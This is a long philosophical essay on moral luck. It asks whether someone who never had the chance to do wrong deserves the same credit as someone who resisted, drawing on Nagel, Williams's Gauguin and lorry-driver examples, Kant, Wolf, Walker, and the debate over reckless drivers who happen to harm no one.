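# Moral luck and whether lacking the opportunity to do wrong makes an agent good

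## Moral luck and the question of untested goodness

Moral luck occurs when people correctly judge someone morally for something that depends in significant part on factors beyond that person's control. It raises the problem of how far chance can affect what people deserve. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem its modern form in two papers of 1976, and Williams later wrote that he had expected the phrase to suggest an oxymoron, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) recounts. Philosophers have argued at least since Plato over whether an offender's punishment should depend on the harm that happened to follow.

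One form of the problem concerns people who have done no wrong. Suppose that two judges retire after long careers without ever having taken a bribe. Judge Ames was offered bribes and refused them, while Judge Bell was never offered one. Both have a clean record, meaning only that they have not done the wrong in question, whatever the reason. It is natural to hesitate to give them the same credit, because Bell's record doesn't show what Bell would have done if offered a bribe. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, the philosopher Robert Hartman describes two equally corrupt judges, only one of whom is assigned, by chance, the case that comes with a bribe. Call that one Judge Cole, who takes the money. If Bell is the other judge, Bell's record is clean only because of how the cases were assigned.

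### The control principle

The puzzle rests on the control principle, the claim that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that if two people differ only because of factors beyond their control, we should not morally assess them differently.

In ordinary cases both claims look right. If a man is annoyed with a woman for stepping on his toes and then learns that someone pushed her, he no longer has reason to blame her. In *Moral Luck*, the revised version of his paper, Nagel (1979) lists involuntary movement, physical force and ignorance of the circumstances as familiar excuses of this sort. But what people do depends on things outside their control in many other ways, which hardly anyone treats as excuses.

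The corollary has odd results when applied to the judges. If Bell would have refused a bribe, Bell deserves as much credit as Ames, despite never having resisted anything, because they differ only in that somebody approached Ames. If Bell would have accepted, Bell deserves as much blame as Cole, who took the money, because they differ only by luck. In both cases, the judgment depends entirely on a counterfactual, a statement about what someone would have done had things been different, whereas ordinary moral judgment gives far more weight to what people actually did.

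Some writers object that "luck" does not mean lack of control. Nobody controls whether the sun rises, for example, but we don't call it lucky when it does. Hartman replies that the problem doesn't depend on the word, because people believe both that control matters to blame and that Cole is more to blame than Bell, and these beliefs conflict whatever "luck" means.

### Kant's jewel

Kant gave the classic statement of the view under threat in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that a good will is good because of its willing, not because of anything it brings about. Even if an ungenerous nature left a person of good will unable to achieve anything, the good will would still shine by itself "like a jewel", provided the person had tried every available means and not merely wished. Kant compared its usefulness to the jewel's setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle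 and attracts people who are not yet experts, but does not determine its worth.

Nagel supposes that Kant would also have said that whether a bad will achieves its evil purposes is morally irrelevant. He cites a passage that applies similar reasoning to temperament, according to which a man who is by nature cold and indifferent to other people's suffering can still find in himself a source of far higher worth than a good-natured temperament would give him. On this view, moral goodness is open to everyone, however badly fortune has treated them in other ways.

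The will that Kant compares to a jewel has been tested, since it belongs to someone who makes the greatest efforts and fails. Kant is therefore defending people whose efforts turn out badly through bad luck. It is much less clear that his argument helps Judge Bell, who never had to make an effort.

Whether Kant denied moral luck is also less certain than most of the literature assumes. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, reads the jewel passage as a claim about moral worth, roughly how good a person's character is, and not about how much praise or blame the person deserves. Elsewhere Kant allows that the bad results of a wrongful action can count against the person who did it. *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* draws on Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim. The householder lies that the victim is out, but the victim has slipped away unnoticed,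 and the murderer meets and kills him on leaving. Kant holds the liar responsible for the death, however unforeseeable it was. Hartman thinks that Kant wrote too little on the subject to show whether such results increase the degree of blame. The jewel passage still describes well what many people believe about morality, even if it is not quite what Kant believed.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel distinguishes four ways luck enters into moral assessment but names only one of them, constitutive luck. The other names come from Daniel Statman and Michael Zimmerman, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*.

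Resultant luck is luck in how one's actions turn out. Two assassins fire with the same aim and intention, but a bird flies into the path of one bullet, so only the other assassin becomes a murderer. In Nagel's more famous case, a reckless driver may or may not meet a pedestrian.

Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices one faces. In an example the philosopher Philip Swenson gave WYDaily (2018), a local news site, Bob and Sally would both steal if they had the opportunity, but only Sally gets one. Bob therefore looks good without having made a choice.

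Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, temperament and dispositions. An envious man hates other people's success even while he congratulates them warmly and does nothing to spoil it. People think less of him for his envy, though he may have had little control over becoming envious.

Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine one's choices. If the laws of nature and the state of the world before Sally's birth together determined that she would steal, she had no control over what determined her choice. This is the old problem of free will. Some philosophers think the category is redundant because constitutive luck already covers what a person is and circumstantial luck covers what happens to the person, which seems to leave nothing else for causal luck to cover.

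Circumstantial luck is the kind of moral luck that matters most for clean records. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* points out that when luck affects results or character, people judge the thing that came by luck, such as a death or a person's envy, but when it affects circumstances, they judge what a person does in them. Sally had the opportunity to steal by luck, but people blame her for the theft. Bob had no opportunity, so he has done nothing for anyone to judge, and it is hard to say what he would be getting credit for if people praised his honesty.

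### How the area of agency shrinks

Nagel applies the control principle to each kind of luck and asks what is left to judge. He discusses character before circumstances, but the argument is easier to follow in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's order, which starts with the results of an action, then moves to the agent's circumstances and then to character.

An assassin does not control whether his victim is wearing a bullet-proof vest, so by the control principle the victim's death cannot add to his guilt, and only his intention is left to judge. Adam Smith held in the eighteenth century that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention, but he admitted that almost nobody's feelings follow this rule. Nagel denies that those feelings are just a passing reaction to bad news. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still on the stairs and before learning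 the result, that this was something awful if the baby has drowned and mere carelessness if not. Sometimes the result even seems to reverse the verdict. The Decembrists, who led Russian troops in revolt against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the men who had followed them.

Many philosophers accept that luck in circumstances and character can affect how much blame a person deserves, but deny that luck in results can. Hartman, who rejects this position, calls it the most popular response to the problem of moral luck.

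Nagel extends the argument to intentions, because they also depend on circumstances. Cole formed the intention to take a bribe because someone offered one, and Cole had no more control over the draw than the assassin had over the vest. If we leave the death out of our assessment, we should also leave out Cole's intention and consider only how people would have acted in other circumstances. Nagel doubts that ordinary morality can do this. "We judge people for what they actually do or fail to do," he writes, and someone who would have been a coward in danger, but never meets any, has a different moral record from someone who runs away. His best-known example is the German who left for Argentina in 1930 and lived harmlessly there, but who might have become a concentration camp officer had he stayed. In a footnote he quotes Thomas Gray's poem about a country churchyard where "some Cromwell, guiltless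 of his country's blood" may lie.

Luck also affects character. What Bell would have done with an offer depends on how greedy or timid Bell is, and genes, parents and companions did much to shape those traits. Kant tries to avoid this problem by ignoring temperament and judging only the choice that a person makes against it. Nagel thinks this is impossible to keep up because, even if a philosopher persuades people that it is irrational to condemn someone for a trait outside the control of the will, the judgments "reappear involuntarily as soon as the argument is over".

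That leaves the bare act of will, but acts of will also have causes, which go back to events before the person existed. A choice without such causes would occur at random, so it would not be under anyone's control either. What a person truly does, and can fairly be judged for, shrinks to what Nagel calls an "extensionless point", a point with no size. He also states the problem as a short argument: people can be responsible only for their own actions, but those actions come largely from things that were not their doing, so they are not responsible even for the things they are responsible for.

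### Why Nagel finds no solution

Nagel rejects the obvious reply that a principle with such a consequence must be false. A counterexample might refute the principle if people had reached it by generalising from a few clear excuses. But they find it convincing because each time they consider a new way in which a person lacked control, the lack seems to matter. Nagel compares this to scepticism about knowledge, where if people consistently applied their everyday standards for knowing something, nobody would count as knowing anything.

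Another response is to hold people responsible for what they actually do, subject to the ordinary excuses, regardless of what else lies behind their actions. Nagel's only objection is that this does not explain why the problem ever troubled anyone. He thinks the trouble comes from two ways of seeing a person. From the inside, people regard their acts as their own and feel guilt or pride about them, and they credit those they judge with selves of the same kind. From the outside, an action is one event among others and a person is one more thing in the world. When everything is seen this way, people can deplore or celebrate events but cannot blame or praise anyone for them. Nagel believes that "in a sense the problem has no solution", because nobody can give up either view and the two do not fit together.

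The step in the argument most open to attack is the one from "she did not control everything that her action depended on" to "she did not control her action". Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, points out that a gunman who hits his target controls the shot in the ordinary sense, although he could not have stopped a hurricane-force wind from deflecting the bullet. Many compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely even if earlier events determine what they do, argue similarly that a person who can recognise good reasons and act on them has the control that responsibility requires, wherever that ability came from. If they are right, luck does not eliminate agency. But this does not settle the case of the two judges, because nobody doubts that Ames controlled the refusal. The question is whether Bell, who had nothing to refuse, deserves less credit for that reason.

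### Blame, praise, character and innocence

The answer depends partly on the kind of credit in question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Nagel never clearly separates two questions: whether luck affects what a person is responsible for, and whether it affects how good or bad the person is. Zimmerman also distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. The assassin who kills is responsible for a death and the one who misses is not, so their responsibility differs in scope, but it does not follow that the killer is more blameworthy, which would be a difference in degree.

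A person can also have a bad trait without being to blame for it. Hartman would say this of someone who grows up in a racist society, who may acquire a bias through no fault of her own. He suspects that much of the feeling that luck cannot matter comes from confusing "no worse a person" with "no more blameworthy". We could then describe the corrupt version of Bell as just as bad a person as Cole but less blameworthy, because Bell took nothing. Some philosophers would disagree because they hold that praise and blame are fundamentally for character traits alone, which makes Bell and Cole equally to blame.

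Praise does not simply mirror blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that minor wrongs may reasonably earn blame, whereas minimally decent behaviour seems too little to earn praise. Honest verdicts are about the least anyone expects of a judge, so Bell may deserve neither blame nor praise. How much praise Ames deserves probably depends on how hard it was to refuse. Lillehammer (2025), in *Moral praise and moral performance*, argues that people can coherently praise someone's conduct for features that person did not and could not control. If so, Ames might earn praise for passing a test that came by chance. Lillehammer also doubts that moral luck is a single problem, and sees a family of issues about how to interpret and assess what people do.

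*Innocentism* (Müller 2022) defines an innocent being as an agent that is not culpable for any wrong. The definition is limited to agents because nobody calls plants or rocks innocent, although they have done no wrong either. Some agents are innocent although they could have done wrong, and others are innocent because they are incapable of wrongdoing or of bearing responsibility for it. Ames and Bell are equally innocent of bribery, even in the version where Bell is corrupt, because wanting a bribe that nobody offers is not taking one. Many people value innocence for its own sake, and *Innocence* (1993) treats it as seemingly the best moral condition, much as a clean thing is better than a soiled one. But innocence is a poor measure of how good someone is because, as Müller points out, people who have done wrong can become better, partly through that experience, though they can never become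 more innocent.

### What a clean record may owe to luck

The kinds of innocence correspond roughly to the things a wrongdoer needs. A medieval Latin sermon attributed, probably wrongly, to Bernard of Clairvaux distinguishes people who cannot do evil, people who do not know it, and people who do not will it. Munzer (2012) quotes the sermon in *Innocence* and adds another distinction. A child of four or five may be strongly disposed not to hurt anyone without ever having thought about it. Munzer uses "mature innocence" for a similar disposition that an adult may reach through reflection and effort, usually after some testing.

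Ames had everything that taking a bribe requires and turned it down. That record comes closest to being Ames's own doing, though the firmness to refuse may itself have been a matter of constitutive luck. Other people's records may owe more to the absence of one or more of the things that wrongdoing, or the harm it does, requires:

- Harm. The person acted wrongly or took a wrongful risk, and by chance nobody suffered. Strictly speaking this person has no clean record, only no victim.
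- Occasion. The person might well have done wrong, but the situation never came up.
- Power. The person lacked the strength, means or position to do it.
- Desire. The person could have done it and felt no pull towards it.
- Understanding. The person, or animal, could not grasp what made the act wrong.

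## Williams on the painter who leaves his family and the lorry driver

Nagel, replying to Williams, asks how luck changes how much blame people deserve. Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that Williams instead asks whether luck can sometimes partly exempt a person from moral judgment. Most of Williams's paper is about how people look back on what they have done and whether they can stand by it, and he turns to morality itself only near the end.

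### The comfort of a value beyond luck

Williams (1981), in the revised version of *Moral Luck*, starts with the ancient philosophers who thought that a happy life was a tranquil one, and that people could reach tranquillity by depending on nothing outside themselves. These philosophers still left something to luck, because although accidents could not hurt the sage, most people lacked the capacity to become sages. Kant's view, by contrast, opens moral worth to everyone. Williams thinks that this is its appeal, and that it offers "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness".

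The comfort depends on a second claim, that moral worth matters more than anything else. If it were only one good among many, it would be a poor consolation for people who had missed the others, and Williams compares it then to a doss-house, a cheap lodging for those with nowhere else to sleep. He accepts, as Nagel does, that luck affects character, but he sets that point aside. He argues against the belief that, at the most important level, luck cannot affect whether a person was justified in what he did.

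### The painter's gamble

Williams's main example is loosely based on Paul Gauguin, the French painter who left his family and went to work in Tahiti. The Gauguin of the example cares about his family and knows his leaving will be grim for them. He goes anyway because he believes that only a different life will let him really be a painter.

When Gauguin leaves, nobody can know whether he will succeed. Williams claims that in such a situation only success can justify the choice. If Gauguin becomes a great painter, he has a basis for thinking that he was right to go, but if he turns out to have no gift, he did the wrong thing and has no such basis.

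This conflicts with the usual idea that a justification must be available at the time of the choice. Williams therefore looks for a moral rule that could have permitted Gauguin to leave. Gauguin cannot use a rule that great artists may neglect their families, because he does not yet know whether he is one. A rule that covers anyone convinced of being a great artist rewards obstinacy and self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable is no improvement, and Williams asks whether Gauguin should have consulted professors of art. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they produce, can say afterwards that it was better that he went. But Williams thinks we learn little about the decision from this, and it seems to imply that the decision gets better as the paintings become more popular.

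### Two ways to fail

If Gauguin has an accident on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again, his family has suffered for nothing, and he has no justification for leaving them. But he has not learned that he was wrong to go, and he never will. Williams calls this extrinsic luck, meaning luck from outside the project.

Intrinsic luck concerns what is central to the project, which for Gauguin is almost entirely whether he is a gifted painter. If he arrives safely, paints for years and produces nothing good, he then knows that he was unjustified, rather than merely lacking a justification. What would prove him wrong, Williams writes, "would not just be that it failed, but that he failed".

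Williams counts Gauguin's talent as luck relative to what Gauguin knew when he decided to leave. Although the talent was part of who he was, he could not be sure then that he had it.

Intrinsic luck can also depend partly on other people. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina leaves her husband for her lover, Vronsky, and remains conscious of the harm this does to others, above all her son. Williams supposes that she could have lived with that knowledge if her new life had gone well, but too much depends on the relationship and it fails, partly because of what Vronsky is like. If Vronsky had died in an accident, that would have been an extrinsic misfortune, and if Anna had then killed herself, she might have thought only that nothing was left for her. In the novel, her suicide is also a response to what she has done. Only the life she hoped for could have justified what she had done, and those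 hopes were "not just negated, but refuted".

### Why the outcome settles what he regrets

Williams accepts that people judge most decisions by how carefully they made them. Someone who invests sensibly and loses money may be sorry about the loss but see no reason to choose differently next time. Gauguin cannot judge his decision this way, because it is not one of a series of similar choices. If he succeeds, painting becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning, so he looks back from a point of view that the decision created, and he cannot fundamentally regret it. If he fails, what he gave up everything else for has proved worthless, and his deepest regret will be about the decision.

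Williams argues here against the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a rational person should always act so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out. Rawls pictured someone planning a whole life with equal concern for every part of it. Williams objects that people's choices shape what they will later want and value, so there is no fixed set of preferences by which to compare possible lives.

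However, an absence of regret is weak evidence that a decision was right. Lang imagines a Gauguin who paints badly for years and then decides that the attempt was worthwhile anyway. His regrets disappear, but this hardly seems to justify what he did to his family. Lang considers six accounts of what could justify Gauguin's decision and finds problems with all of them. The value of the paintings alone cannot justify it, because then it would not matter whether Gauguin failed through injury or lack of talent. That account also would not fit Anna, who could only have gained her own fulfilment. The most promising account relies on the change in Gauguin's outlook, but a defender of morality can reply that he has merely stopped caring about moral demands as he used to.

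### The lorry driver

Williams's other famous example concerns a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams uses it to introduce agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own past actions or actions they see themselves as having taken part in. Anyone can regret the child's death, but the driver regrets that he killed the child, and he thinks about how he might have acted differently.

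The driver's feelings differ even from those of a passenger in the cab, unless the passenger starts to think that he too could have prevented the accident. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver, partly by telling him that it was not his fault. They want him to feel more as a spectator would, but if he came to feel that way too easily, they would begin to have doubts about him.

Agent-regret also differs from the belief that one ought to pay for damage. To tell them apart, Williams asks whether the person would be just as satisfied if an insurance company paid. For a dented car, the person may be, and nobody would object. Insurance cannot make up for a child's death, and the driver may want to do something for the family even though he cannot compensate them either. Sometimes there is nothing he can do, but he still wishes there were. Williams admits that such feelings can become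 irrational and self-punishing, but he thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to have them, and that only "an insane concept of rationality" would require people to be free of them.

His reason is that what people deliberately do is bound up with much that they did not intend, and they cannot disown all the unintended part and keep their sense of themselves as agents. Williams mentions Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father and married his mother. In Sophocles's last play about him, Oedipus says that he did not do it, but by then he is blind and in exile, and his listeners treat him as quite special because he did.

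The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Brian Rosebury with a simpler explanation of the driver's feelings. Real drivers can almost never be certain that they did everything possible. They might have driven a little more slowly or noticed the child earlier, so they can reasonably wonder whether they were at fault. This probably explains much of what drivers feel after accidents, but perhaps not all of it. Even if a recording proved that nobody could have stopped in time, it would be strange for the driver to go home feeling exactly as the passenger did.

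Nagel thinks the faultless driver does not have bad moral luck, because he will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. On Nagel's view, the driver would have bad moral luck if he had neglected his brakes, though philosophers dispute whether the death would then make him more blameworthy.

### Whether the painter's justification is moral

The driver wishes he had acted otherwise, whereas a successful Gauguin may regret what his family went through without wishing, all things considered, that he had stayed. Nagel replies that this feeling need not be moral. Even Williams says that success may not enable Gauguin to justify himself to the people he hurt. In that case, Nagel argues, the example shows something about Gauguin's deepest feelings but does not show that morality is subject to luck. If the later judgment were moral, Gauguin could have said beforehand that leaving would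 be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not, but few people would have accepted that claim at the time.

Williams answers that an action can be morally justified even if someone still has a legitimate complaint about it. Politicians sometimes cheat or injure a few people to achieve something that everyone else has reason to welcome, and the victims may properly refuse to accept the justification. He then allows that Gauguin's justification may not be moral. Even so, because Gauguin cares about the people he is leaving and will have only his regrets if he fails, he runs "a risk within morality" that a man who felt nothing for his family would not run.

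Another difficulty is that Williams doesn't say exactly what he means by rational justification, the subject of most of the paper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the question to be whether Gauguin had good reason to expect that leaving would help him become a great painter. On the usual view, that depends on what he knew when he left. If he had never painted anything and just felt that he had greatness in him, his decision was irrational even if he later succeeded. This is a strong objection if it interprets Williams correctly. But Williams agrees that one can assess how well Gauguin thought the matter through, and only denies that Gauguin will later see his decision mainly in those terms. He seems to use "justified" to mean something closer to being able to stand by a decision. Success can probably allow Gauguin to stand by his, but it is less clear why that should matter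 to anyone else.

Williams's argument leads to a dilemma. If Gauguin's success makes his choice morally right, then moral justification depends on luck. If the choice remains morally wrong but we are still right to be glad he made it, then moral value is not always the most important kind. Either way, people lose the comfort that Williams described. One reply in the encyclopedia is that moral value could be important without being supreme, but this concedes much of what Williams wanted. A better reply, also in the encyclopedia, is that gratitude for the paintings may be a bad guide to whether Gauguin should have gone. People can be glad that a friend exists without approving of the affair that led to the friend's birth. The philosopher Susan Mendus argues instead that art does compete with morality but is just as free from luck, because even a Gauguin who fails has reason to think that trying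 was worthwhile.

### Morality and ethics

Williams returned to the subject in *Moral Luck: A Postscript* (1993), partly because some readers had wrongly taken him to be attacking every kind of morality. He proposed to use "morality" only for one local system of ideas, which puts special weight on resisting luck and expects moral reasoning to end in obligations. Part of its point, he wrote, is "to provide a shelter against luck". He used "ethics" as the wider term, covering the question of how to live and any scheme that regulates people's relations through informal sanctions and the dispositions they have absorbed. He admitted that hardly anyone had adopted his terminology.

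By then he had already criticised what he called the morality system in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). In *A Shelter from Luck*, Queloz (2022) lists its parts as special conceptions of value, motivation, obligation, practical necessity, responsibility, voluntariness, blame and guilt, and warns that such a list can look like a collection of things Williams happened to dislike. Obligation is central to the system, and Lang explains that within it only another obligation can outweigh an obligation, so Gauguin could leave his family only if he had a duty to paint. Williams thinks people can feel that they must do something without having a duty to do it.

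Giving up the morality system would not free Gauguin from criticism, because Williams counts concern for the people one's actions directly affect as part of ethics. In the *Postscript*, Williams also questions why it should matter so much whether a reaction is moral. He asks whether, if everyone including himself hated and despised him, it would be any comfort to learn that their reactions were not moral. This is a fair reply to Nagel, who had relied on the distinction between moral and non-moral reactions. But it also makes it harder to say what Gauguin gains from his success, since his family can still reproach him.

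### Wolf's nameless virtue

Williams does not fully explain why the lorry driver should feel so bad if his friends are right to tell him not to. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, offers an explanation using a driver who is slightly at fault because he put off having his brakes checked. She imagines him thinking that thousands of people are just as negligent every day and that he is no more a murderer than they are. Even if he is right and blames himself for his negligence as much as he should, Wolf finds him disturbing because he identifies only with what he willed and thinks of the child's death as having relatively little to do with him.

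Wolf thinks he lacks a virtue that has no name. People who have it take more responsibility for their actions and the consequences than an impartial bystander would assign to them. Someone who breaks a vase offers to pay for it even if it is unclear whose fault it was, and someone who offends another person by accident apologises instead of getting defensive. As with other virtues, people can overdo it. Wolf doubts, for example, that all Germans ought to feel responsible for the consequences of the Third Reich.

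Wolf gives two reasons for regarding this as a virtue. The first is that it resembles generosity, because it involves giving more than justice requires. But generosity does not explain why people expect an offer from the person who broke the vase and would be slightly puzzled by one from somebody who only saw it happen. The second is that people affect one another by accident all the time, and those who count only their intentions as their own cut themselves off from others. Wolf regards this as a matter of psychic health as much as of morality.

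On Wolf's account, the driver and his friends can both be right. The friends are talking about how much blame he deserves, which she thinks depends only on how negligent he was, while the driver is taking responsibility for a death.

### Walker's impure agents

Walker (1991), in *Moral Luck and the Virtues of Impure Agency*, goes further than Wolf and rejects the control principle, which she says philosophers have left "curiously undefended". She holds that "responsibilities outrun control", and that people who understand their situation accept this. She calls such people impure agents and contrasts them with imaginary pure agents, who are responsible only for what they control.

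Walker asks what it would be like to live among pure agents. Parents choose to have a child but not to have a sickly one. A man chooses his friend but does not choose for the friend's wife to die and the friend to turn to him in desperation. Walker thinks pure agents could disclaim such demands and walk away from disasters they had helped to cause. This would make them enviably free, but nobody could depend on them.

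Impure agents need particular virtues to deal with bad luck. Integrity lets them keep their moral commitments when they face a severe test or have caused something terrible. Grace is the ability to live with what they cannot repair, and to accept forgiveness without displaying their guilt. Both depend on lucidity, a clear view of what has happened and what they can still do about it.

Walker's picture of pure agents is probably too bleak. The control principle limits what we can assess people for, but it does not imply that people have only the duties they choose. Its defenders can agree that the man has a duty to his grieving friend, and blame him if he could have helped but did not. Her argument works better against the view that all special responsibilities come from consent. It also has force when someone has caused harm without fault, since a strict defender of the control principle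 has trouble explaining why the driver in particular should do something for the child's family.

### A clean record without the shelter

The lorry driver did nothing wrong, but he killed a child, and his innocence does not allow him to think of the death as a passenger would. Gauguin has wronged his family even if he succeeds as a painter, yet he might not wish that he had stayed at home. If Williams is right about both men, having done no wrong does not guarantee that people can look back on their lives in peace, and it is not always what matters most to them.

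Williams does not discuss people like Judge Bell, who never had the chance to take a bribe, but his argument has consequences for them. A follower of Kant could tell Bell that an honest will has the most important kind of worth, and has it in full whether or not anyone tests it. Williams denies that any supreme kind of worth is immune to luck, so Bell cannot appeal to a hidden merit to make up for an easy career. Luck helped to keep Bell's verdicts honest, but that does not make them worthless. Williams thinks that some of what people have done matters to who they are simply because it happened.

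The virtues that Wolf and Walker describe are also hard to detect in someone whose life has gone smoothly. Walker says that only a challenge can prove integrity, so Bell may have as much of it as Judge Ames, who turned bribes down, but no one could tell. Wolf points out that a negligent driver who has an accident can then show the nameless virtue Wolf describes, or the lack of it, while an equally negligent driver who gets home safely has no occasion to do so. She leaves open whether her view extends to luck in people's circumstances. If it does, Bell has reason to see an untroubled career as partly luck, and to be slow to look down on Judge Cole, who was offered a bribe and took it.

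## The reckless driver who hits no one

Williams's lorry driver was not at fault, but most of the debate about luck in results concerns people who were. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor (2007) describe two men, Arnold and Brian, who drive home drunk from a party and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian hits and kills a pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is a child, and that both men drank the same amount, drove equally badly and knew equally well that they should not be driving.

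Luck can also separate deliberate wrongdoers. Suppose two equally determined gunmen shoot at their targets, and a bird flies into the path of one bullet. Arnold and the gunman who missed did nothing to bring about the better result. The question is whether that result makes them less blameworthy, or whether they are just as blameworthy but for fewer things.

### Responsible for more, or more to blame

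Brian did something worse than Arnold in several senses, and not all of them involve blame. Enoch and Marmor point out that people call one earthquake worse than another because it killed more people. In that sense, a drunken journey that kills a child is a worse event than one that doesn't.

Brian killed someone and Arnold did not, but people are not morally responsible for everything that is true of their actions. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would have deprived millions of people of it, yet few would hold him morally responsible for that. Enoch and Marmor think that we rightly hold him responsible for her death because a death is the kind of thing that drunk driving is likely to cause, and drivers, including Arnold, know this.

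Adam Smith's rule is that praise and blame belong to "the intention or affection of the heart". Under this rule, the two gunmen are equally to blame, and so are the two drivers if we count their indifference to other people's safety as an affection of the heart. Smith noticed that people accept the rule in the abstract, but that the actual consequences greatly affect their feelings about particular cases.

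Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility lets us keep Smith's rule without denying that Brian killed a child. The death widens the scope of Brian's responsibility, but he may still be blameworthy to the same degree as Arnold. Zimmerman thinks only degree matters to how we should assess the two men. He writes that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing", a line Andrew Khoury quotes in his handbook chapter *Moral Luck*.

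The distinction shows that equal blame is a consistent position, but not that it is correct. Sometimes a person who is responsible for more is also more blameworthy. Someone who robs two shops is normally more to blame than someone who robs one. Zimmerman's side therefore needs to explain why the child's death is unlike the second robbery. The obvious explanation is that the second robbery required another wrongful choice and the death did not. Whether this is enough depends on whether people can be blamed only for their choices.

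### The case for equal blame

People who think Arnold and Brian are equally to blame have to explain why Brian seems so much worse. One explanation is that in real life nobody knows exactly how drunk each driver was or how determined each gunman was, so we infer it from what happened. A gunman's killing his victim is some evidence that he had a definite plan and was serious about it. An accident is likewise some evidence of recklessness, so people who hear that Brian killed a child may reasonably suspect that he was driving worse than Arnold.

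This explanation probably accounts for many everyday judgments, but it gives no reason to blame Brian more once we know that the two men drove identically. Other evidence, such as a recording of both journeys, might even show that Arnold drove more recklessly.

David Enoch later compared moral choices to a basketball coach's decision, in an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The game is tied with seconds left, and the coach must decide who should take the final shot. Picking the player most likely to score is a good decision even if he misses, and picking a poor shooter on a whim is a bad one even if the ball goes in. We can judge the coach's decision without looking at the score, and Enoch thinks we can judge moral choices in the same way. He adds that we have reason to care about such judgments because how well people choose predicts their future behaviour better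 than how one choice turned out.

One objection is that people often do use past results to predict what someone will do. This is not very damaging, because people can be bad at prediction, and a single shot is little evidence of a coach's judgment if we already know how she made her decision. A more serious objection is that the comparison shows only that we *can* judge choices apart from their results, not that moral blame is a judgment of this kind. Williams would probably have resisted the comparison even for some non-moral decisions, since he thought only success could justify Gauguin's choice to leave his family and paint.

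Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, argues for equal blame without relying on the idea of control. He thinks blame involves moral anger, especially resentment, which is appropriate only if someone has failed to show others the regard they are owed. A malicious plan shows such a failure, as does indifference to whom one might run over. But a death is not itself a failure of regard, and neither is the fact that a particular person caused it. A bad result may make the failure more noticeable and people more willing to blame, but it does not make the person deserve more blame.

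Talbert tests this view on some cases by the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In one, two assassins shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet would have killed him. In another, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. It is difficult to say which pair of assassins contributed more to the death they caused:

- If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin of the ordinary victim contributed more, because each supplied enough to kill him.
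- If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, each assassin of the hardy victim contributed more, because he would have survived if either had held fire.

Suppose we know everything about the assassins' motives, intentions and attitudes to killing, but cannot decide between these theories of causation. If blame depended on how much each assassin contributed to the death, we would have to settle the theory before we knew how much to blame them. Talbert finds this strange, because someone who changes their mind about the nature of causation has not learned anything that should make them resent one pair of assassins more than the other. He says the same about a case with a hundred assassins, each of whom presses a button that is enough to kill the victim. Bernstein thinks the large number reduces each one's responsibility for the death, but it does not make any of their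 intentions less offensive.

Someone who believes in unequal blame could reply that blame depends on whether a person killed, not on how large a part they played. But in another of Bernstein's cases, which Talbert discusses, an assassin's shot misses and wakes a sleeping cassowary, a large flightless bird, which mauls the victim to death. People may disagree about whether the assassin is responsible for the death, but they don't seem to need to settle that before deciding how angry to be with him.

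Talbert's cases make it hard to believe that blame varies with every causal detail. They are less decisive about Brian, because nobody doubts that he killed the child, and Talbert's opponents will deny that blame depends only on a failure of regard.

### The case for unequal blame

Smith treated people's stronger feelings about harmful results as a departure from the correct rule. Michael Moore instead treats them as evidence that the rule is wrong. He points out that we resent people who cause harm more than people who try to cause it and fail, and that we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. When deciding what to do, we also feel that the consequences affect the moral quality of our choice. Moore thinks the best explanation of these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

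Guilt is probably Moore's best example. Arnold may be ashamed of himself and resolve never to drive drunk again, but he can get on with his life. If Brian recovered as quickly, people would think worse of him. Moore argues that once we accept that Brian should blame himself more, we have no good reason to deny that he is more to blame.

Enoch and Marmor agree that Brian should feel worse, but, like Rosebury on the lorry driver, they attribute this partly to doubt about how far he was at fault. To remove that doubt, they imagine someone facing two handles. One will prevent a disaster that would otherwise kill a hundred people, and the other does nothing. She can pull only one, has no idea which is which, and pulls the wrong one. She could not have known or done anything more. They think it would be quite natural to call her irrational if she reproached herself for the deaths.

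This is a good reason to doubt that causing harm is enough to make guilt appropriate. But unlike Brian, the woman did nothing wrong, so Moore can say that greater harm makes people guiltier only if they were already at fault.

Michael Otsuka offers a reason why fault should make this difference. He borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on economic equality. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when someone could have foreseen the risk and declined it. Brute luck is how things turn out when the person took no such gamble. If a careful driver kills a dog that runs into the road, that is brute luck, and the driver is not to blame. But a reckless driver has freely gambled with the safety of others. He could have avoided all blame by driving carefully or staying at home, so Otsuka thinks it is not unfair if how much blame he deserves depends on how the gamble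 turns out. On this view, the owner of a dog he killed can reasonably resent him more than an owner whose dog got out of the way could.

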